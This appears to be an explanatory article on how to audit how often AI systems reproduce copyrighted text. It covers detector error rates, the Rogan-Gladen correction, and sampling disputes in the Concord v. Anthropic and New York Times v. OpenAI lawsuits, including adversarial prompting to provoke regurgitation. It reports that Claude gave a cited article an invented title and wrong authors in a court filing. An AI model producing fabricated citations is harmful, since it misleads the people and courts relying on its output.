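The article's writer chose the numbers and advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who gain from stricter checks, but real reviews show the same gap. The article cites a 2024 comparison in which recall was 91% by the elusion method and 55% by the full sample. In the Redgrave study, the 24 reviewers had found every responsive document according to the elusion test, but only 64% according to the random sample of the whole collection.

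In a lawsuit over insulin prices, a federal judge in New Jersey considered how to validate a software-assisted document review. Express Scripts, one of the defendants, had proposed its own method, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The judge found that the company hadn't shown its method to be reasonable and ordered sampling from the full set of documents, ACEDS reports. An auditor of AI outputs would likewise need samples of confirmed flags, dismissed flags and unflagged outputs. The people who recheck them should not know which group an output came from, because someone who knows that colleagues rejected an output is more likely to reject it too.

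### Looking where the misses are

An auditor who can read only 3,000 unflagged outputs will find more copies by sampling heavily just below the threshold. In the bell-curve example, where scores centre on 0 for innocent outputs and 2 for copies, a 1% false positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33. With 100 copies in a million outputs, the detector misses about 63. About 13 of these score between 2 and 2.33, a band that contains about 12,800 outputs. A random sample of 3,000 from this band would include about three copies, while a random sample of 3,000 from all the unflagged outputs would usually include none.

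The auditor must then weight the results, as in the Begg and Greenes correction. An auditor who has read about 23% of the band would count each copy found there as about four. The sample does not cover the other 50 misses, which score below 2. The auditor therefore also needs a smaller random sample from that range, which will have the same weakness as any clean sample.

Copies with changed wording may score far below the threshold. The auditor can look for them by using a different kind of detector, such as an embedding search, to choose which outputs to read. This should find some of the paraphrases that a word-matching detector misses, although most of the outputs it selects will be uncopied text on the same subject.

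Planting known copies lets the auditor estimate the detector's sensitivity even when real copies are rare. The auditor makes them from indexed passages, as for calibration, and mixes them with the real outputs before the detector runs. If the detector catches 270 of 300 planted copies, its estimated sensitivity to copies of that kind is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 93%. The rarity of real copies does not affect this interval.

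The 90% estimate applies only to copies like the planted ones. If the planted copies are exact and the real ones are loose paraphrases, the estimate will be far too high. An auditor can report sensitivity separately for exact copies, copies with a few changed names, and paraphrases, without guessing how common each kind is.

The auditor can also test the reviewers by adding planted copies and outputs known not to be copies to the queue of flags, then counting how many of each the reviewers get right. The known non-copies fill the gap in LiCoEval's expert panel, which saw only flagged pairs. Regular planting may also keep reviewers alert by making copies less rare in the queue. But if the auditor plants copies only during a test, reviewers will probably do better in the test than in ordinary work, where they see far fewer copies. The planted items should look like the others, because reviewers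 will soon learn to recognise them if they all come from the same ten novels.

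## Estimating how often a system copies

An auditor can also estimate how often the system copies. Testing the detector on planted copies and on outputs known to be innocent gives estimates of its error rates, which the auditor can use to correct the share of outputs the detector flags.

Suppose a system copies in 0.006% of its outputs, and an auditor checks five million outputs using a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.01% false positive rate. The sample contains 300 copies. The detector flags 270 of them, along with about 500 outputs that are not copies. The total of about 770 flags is 0.0154% of the sample, about 2.6 times the true rate.

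### Working back from the flags

The flags are the copies that the detector caught plus its false alarms, so

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the false positive rate from the share flagged, then divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In the example, (0.0154% − 0.01%) / (90% − 0.01%) gives back 0.006%.

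The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the real rate is 0.015%, the detector raises 750 false flags and 1,020 flags in all. An auditor who assumes a rate of 0.01% subtracts 500, divides the remaining 520 by 0.9 and reports 578 copies, nearly double the true number. If the real rate is 0.005%, the same auditor reports 22 copies. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. If the real sensitivity is 80% rather than the assumed 90%, the auditor reports 267 copies instead of 300.

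The formula's denominator is Youden's J. If a detector flags copies only slightly more often than innocent outputs, J is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the other figures.

An auditor who is only comparing two versions of a model can often avoid the problem. If the detector's error rates are the same for both versions, the false positive rate cancels out, and the change in prevalence equals the change in the share flagged divided by J. If the detector flags 770 of five million outputs from the first version and 1,040 of five million from the second, the second version produced about 300 more copies, whatever the false positive rate was.

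### Intervals and negative estimates

The corrected estimate is uncertain because the number of flags varies by chance and because the auditor has measured both error rates on limited samples. An approximate formula for its variance adds the three together:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m* + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*k*] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *q* is the share flagged among *n* outputs, *f* is the false positive rate measured on *m* innocent outputs, *s* is the sensitivity measured on *k* planted copies, and *p* is the estimated prevalence. The 95% interval runs about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. For the example, with 300 planted copies, the intervals are:

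| Innocent outputs used to measure the false positive rate | 95% interval for the number of copies (true number 300) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | −50 to 650 |
| 1 million | 175 to 425 |
| 5 million | 222 to 378 |

The innocent outputs add far more uncertainty than the planted copies, which add almost none. A sample of 100,000 innocent outputs is too small to show that the system copies at all.

The correction can also give a negative number. An auditor who tests 100,000 innocent outputs expects ten false flags but may see 16 by chance. At that false positive rate of 0.016%, the correction subtracts 800 flags from a total of 770, and the estimate comes out at minus 33 copies. This result is best read as consistent with no copying, and the auditor can report zero with the upper end of the interval. But an auditor who averages monthly estimates should keep the negative ones, because rounding them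 up to zero makes the average too high. An estimate far below zero suggests that the innocent outputs used for calibration were more likely to be falsely flagged than those in the audit.

When copying is this rare, reading the flags is usually better than applying the correction. At five minutes each, 770 flags take about 64 hours. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 270 copies, and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 300, with an interval of about 262 to 338. That interval is narrower than any in the table, and the estimate doesn't use the false positive rate. The correction is more useful when there are too many flags to read.

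### AI text on the web

Visokay and colleagues had that problem when they used 5.1 million web pages to estimate that AI text had reached about 24% of pages by August 2026. Their model is a more elaborate form of the same correction that estimates the prevalence and the error rates together. It keeps the prevalence between 0 and 100%, so it can't return a negative answer.

Their main detector, the open version of Pangram, used a threshold chosen to flag 1% of human text in benchmark collections. On web pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages in English and another language. With the 1% benchmark rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the simple formula would have put the share of bilingual pages containing AI text at about 38%.

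To check that these flags were mistakes, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the early pages. The open model had flagged 1,593 of these pages, while the commercial detector flagged only two others. On a benchmark, the commercial detector had missed only 4% of the AI texts that the open model caught, so it would almost certainly have flagged many of the 1,593 if they had contained AI text. The false flags also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Boilerplate could also cause false flags in a copy detector.

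Sensitivity was harder to measure, because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written. The researchers relied on benchmark collections and left out one that came from the same source as the detector's training data. Leaving it out lowered the estimated sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. If they had kept it, they would have underestimated the prevalence by about 20%.

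For other languages, the estimated sensitivity was only 36.3%, based on text from 2023-era models. The result depends mostly on Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, had an estimated J between −0.06 and 0.04 on the English and bilingual pages of the control period.

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is narrower than the evidence about sensitivity seems to justify. The model allows sensitivity to have changed once since 2022, but a less sensitive detector and a lower prevalence would look the same in the web data, so the size of that change depends largely on an assumption. The researchers put AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages. Lowering the sensitivity from 72.5% to 65% would raise that estimate to about 37%, using the simple formula and a false positive rate of 4.5%. Even so, the correction is a clear improvement on reporting only the share flagged, which they say the Pew Research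 Center did in its own study of English-language pages.

### How large a sample: Concord v. Anthropic

An auditor also has to decide how many outputs to sample. Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic over song lyrics in the answers of its chatbot, Claude. The court ordered Anthropic to hand over a "statistically significant" sample of prompts and outputs, but the two sides could not agree on its size.

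They used the same formula. If a share *p* of all outputs has some feature, a random sample of *n* outputs will contain about *np* of them, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard deviations. Dividing it by *np* gives the relative margin *E*, the margin as a fraction of the rate itself, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *E*²).

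Both sides accepted a prevalence of 0.006% for the calculation, so they differed only over the margin:

| | Sample size | Relative margin of error | Expected cases at 0.006% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 1 million | About 25% | 60 |
| Publishers' proposal | 24.5 million | About 5% | 1,470 |
| Court's order | 5 million | About 11.3% | 300 |

The relative margin is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases, so halving it requires four times as many outputs. For a margin of exactly 5%, the formula gives 25.6 million outputs. The publishers' slightly lower figure may include an adjustment for the finite number of records, which Anthropic put in the hundreds of millions.

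In *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025), Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, defended the 25% margin as widely accepted for extremely rare events and said that oversized samples waste resources. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers replied that 25% was at the outer edge of standard practice. They also objected to assuming a single prevalence for everything they wanted to study, such as an Anthropic founder's own searches for lyrics. This second objection is a good one, because if something happens in one output in a million, a sample of five million will contain about five cases, and the margin will be about 88%.

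The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set a sample of five million prompt-output pairs, with a margin of error of 11.3%. Experts for both sides had accepted margins between 10% and 25%. The judge also struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that supported the 25% margin. Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format its citations, and Claude had given a real article an invented title and the wrong authors. The judge said this hurt the declaration's credibility and was a factor in the decision.

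Anthropic wanted a random sample from the whole six months of data. It objected to the publishers' plan to use fixed calendar days because traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, and because the publishers' own investigators may have been testing Claude around the day they sued. The court ordered random samples of 2.5 million pairs from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and 2.5 million from the 156 days after it. Each sample has a margin of error of about 16%.

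An auditor who samples the periods before and after the lawsuit equally has to weight each period's rate by its share of the traffic. Suppose the later period had 90% of the traffic, and users asked for lyrics in 0.01% of conversations before the lawsuit and 0.004% after it. The pooled sample would show a rate of 0.007%, but the rate over the whole six months would be 0.0046%.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every case and flags nothing else by mistake. That may be nearly true for lyrics requests, the rare event in the calculation, because people can recognise them by reading them. Copying is harder to recognise. With the detector from the start of this section, the court's sample would yield 770 flags, and the formula would give a margin of about 7% around a rate 2.6 times too high. The publishers' larger sample would shrink the margin to about 3% around the same wrong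 rate. An auditor with such a detector would do better to put the extra effort into reading flags or measuring the false positive rate.

Requests for lyrics are more common than copied lyrics, because Claude may refuse or get the words wrong. If one request in ten led to a copy, the five million pairs would contain about 30 copies, with a margin of error of about 36%.

### Twenty-four cases in 20 million conversations

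The New York Times case has produced the largest public count of copying in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 verbatim regurgitations of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000 conversations.

For rare independent events, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and 24 observed cases are consistent with a true average between 15.4 and 35.7. The rate could therefore be anywhere from one conversation in 1.3 million to one in 560,000. To reach the precision the court wanted in the Concord case, the expert would have needed about 300 cases, which at the observed rate means sampling about 250 million conversations.

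This interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It assumes that the search found every copy and that the sample was representative. If the search found only half the copies, for instance because users had asked for small changes to the wording, the best estimate would double.

According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates:

| Publisher | Rate of regurgitation |
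|---|---|
| The New York Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% |

Each figure presumably covers only that publisher's own articles, so the low ones are consistent with the 0.00012%. If the experts used comparable samples, the four figures add up to 0.00014%, which is inside the interval.

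The rate also depends on the unit. In the parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages from the authors' 212 books in the same 20 million conversations, which OpenAI gives as 0.00007% of conversations. The conversations contained 95 million outputs, so the rate per output is about 0.000015%, roughly a fifth of the rate per conversation. Twelve of the 14 passages had 32 words or fewer and the other two had 67 and 122, so an auditor who required a run of 50 words would have counted only two.

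These rates cover only certain articles and 212 books. A search for all copyrighted text would find more copying, so none of them is ChatGPT's overall copying rate. Even a tiny rate can mean many copies when a billion people use the system. At 0.00012%, about 1,200 of every billion conversations (range about 770 to 1,800) would repeat one of the publishers' articles.

### What a model can be made to repeat

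Both sides also tried to provoke copying, with very different results:

| Who ran the test | Effort | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, asking about articles | Over 68,000 outputs | 710 random articles | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert, using adversarial prompts | Over 9,400 prompts | 19 articles, one per news outlet | 2.3% of the content on average |
| Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Their articles | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, and under 4.4% of each of those on average |
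| The authors' expert | Over 5.3 million prompts | The authors' books | Longest passage 1,899 words, or 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones* |

The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 68,000 outputs is consistent with a rate of up to 0.0044%, about 37 times the rate in the chat logs. Outputs about the same article aren't independent, so it is better to count articles. With no cases among 710 articles, as many as 0.42% of all the articles could still be affected, or about 46,000 of the 10.8 million the publishers are suing over.

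An average of 2.3% over 19 articles could mean a sentence from each, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the others. It is also higher than the publishers' result, which was under 4.4% of the text in under 2.6% of the articles, or at most about 0.1% of their total content. OpenAI's expert used about 500 prompts per article, while 250 million prompts spread over ten million articles would be about 25 each. The two studies may have counted matches differently, but the extra effort per article probably explains part of the difference. A rate found by provoking copying depends on how hard the testers tried, so 2.6% is not an upper limit on what the models have memorised.

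The log search measures the share of users' conversations that contain a copy, while the provoked tests measure the share of works, or of their text, that a determined person can extract. The first rate depends on what people ask for as well as on what the model has memorised. A model could have memorised thousands of articles and almost never repeat them, because hardly anyone asks ChatGPT to recite old news. The rate in the logs could also be high for a model that had memorised only one famous song, if users often requested it.

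OpenAI calls the publishers' methods extreme because their experts needed a copy of each article to write the prompts, used non-public models, and changed settings that the ordinary ChatGPT doesn't offer. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that the court should judge the purpose of AI training by outputs under realistic conditions. That is a good reason to use the logs to judge whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers for its readers, but the provoked tests are still relevant to whether the model contains the articles. The Munich court had to decide whether the model had memorised GEMA's lyrics, and nine songs were enough for that, however rarely users asked for them.

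### The dispute over the logs

The publishers say the 20 million conversations aren't a fair sample. According to their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which would have contained about 144 copies at OpenAI's rate. OpenAI argued that processing so many would cost too much, and the publishers accepted 20 million as a first step.

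According to the motion, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The Times sued in December 2023, and kept deleting them after the court ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. By the time it produced the sample, more than a million of the selected conversations no longer existed, and OpenAI replaced them. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, the replacements make up about 9% of the sample, which the publishers round to 10%. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question.

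A replacement skews the estimate only if the lost conversations differed from the others. Suppose the lost tenth contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest. The overall rate would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as high, or about 0.00023%. At a hundred times the rate, the overall rate would be about 0.0013%, or one conversation in 76,000. The substitutions could therefore make OpenAI's figure badly wrong, but copying would still be rare.

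The earlier deletions could matter more. Conversations that users deleted or held in temporary chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep, may never have been eligible for selection, and we can't calculate from the surviving logs how often they contained copies.

The publishers also complain about redactions. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion of them, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which hampered their searches. This would lower the sensitivity of those searches, so the low rates they found can't fully confirm OpenAI's.

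In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations, from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The filter is a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether a string is probably on a list. OpenAI filled it with training passages that its tests had found the models likely to repeat. Logs made while the filter was running show how often copies got past it, so they understate how often the model itself generates copies. An auditor should estimate the copying rate separately for the periods before and after the filter was installed.

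Adding the older logs doesn't seem to have raised the rate. OpenAI counts 68 alleged regurgitations of news articles in both sides' expert reports, from 108 million conversations, a total that probably combines the sample of 20 million with the 88 million older ones. The rate is 0.00006%, about half what OpenAI's expert found in the sample alone. In the authors' lawsuit, their expert found 31 passages in 108 million conversations, also a lower rate than in the 20 million. This is some evidence that copying was not much more common before the filter. But the experts may have used different standards for a match, and the publishers say that the older collections contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages.

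That gap matters because a model that fetches an article can repeat it without having memorised it. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in October 2026 that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. An auditor could distinguish fetched copies from memorised ones by recording whether the model had searched the web before each answer.

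The sanctions motion includes OpenAI's replies only as the publishers quote them. OpenAI had told the court that it could not search its logs for the publishers' articles, but the publishers say its own witness later contradicted this in testimony. OpenAI also said that the older conversations came from the same pool of data as the sample, were incomplete and unrepresentative, and would threaten users' privacy if handed over. It described its redactions as "intentionally robust".

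Its strongest answer is that the publishers' own experts also found very low rates. But those experts worked with logs from OpenAI, so their agreement supports the search method more than the choice of sample. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat as established that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial regurgitation. In March, Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions. The new motion was still pending in September, when both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central questions without a trial, and the publishers left their claims about ChatGPT's outputs out of that request pending the sanctions ruling, according to PPC Land.

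On 23 October the publishers asked Stein to reject OpenAI's request, as PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reported. He had not ruled by 2 November 2026. If he bars the sample, OpenAI will no longer be able to use the 0.00012% rate in its defence, but the publishers will still lack a representative set of logs to calculate a better one.
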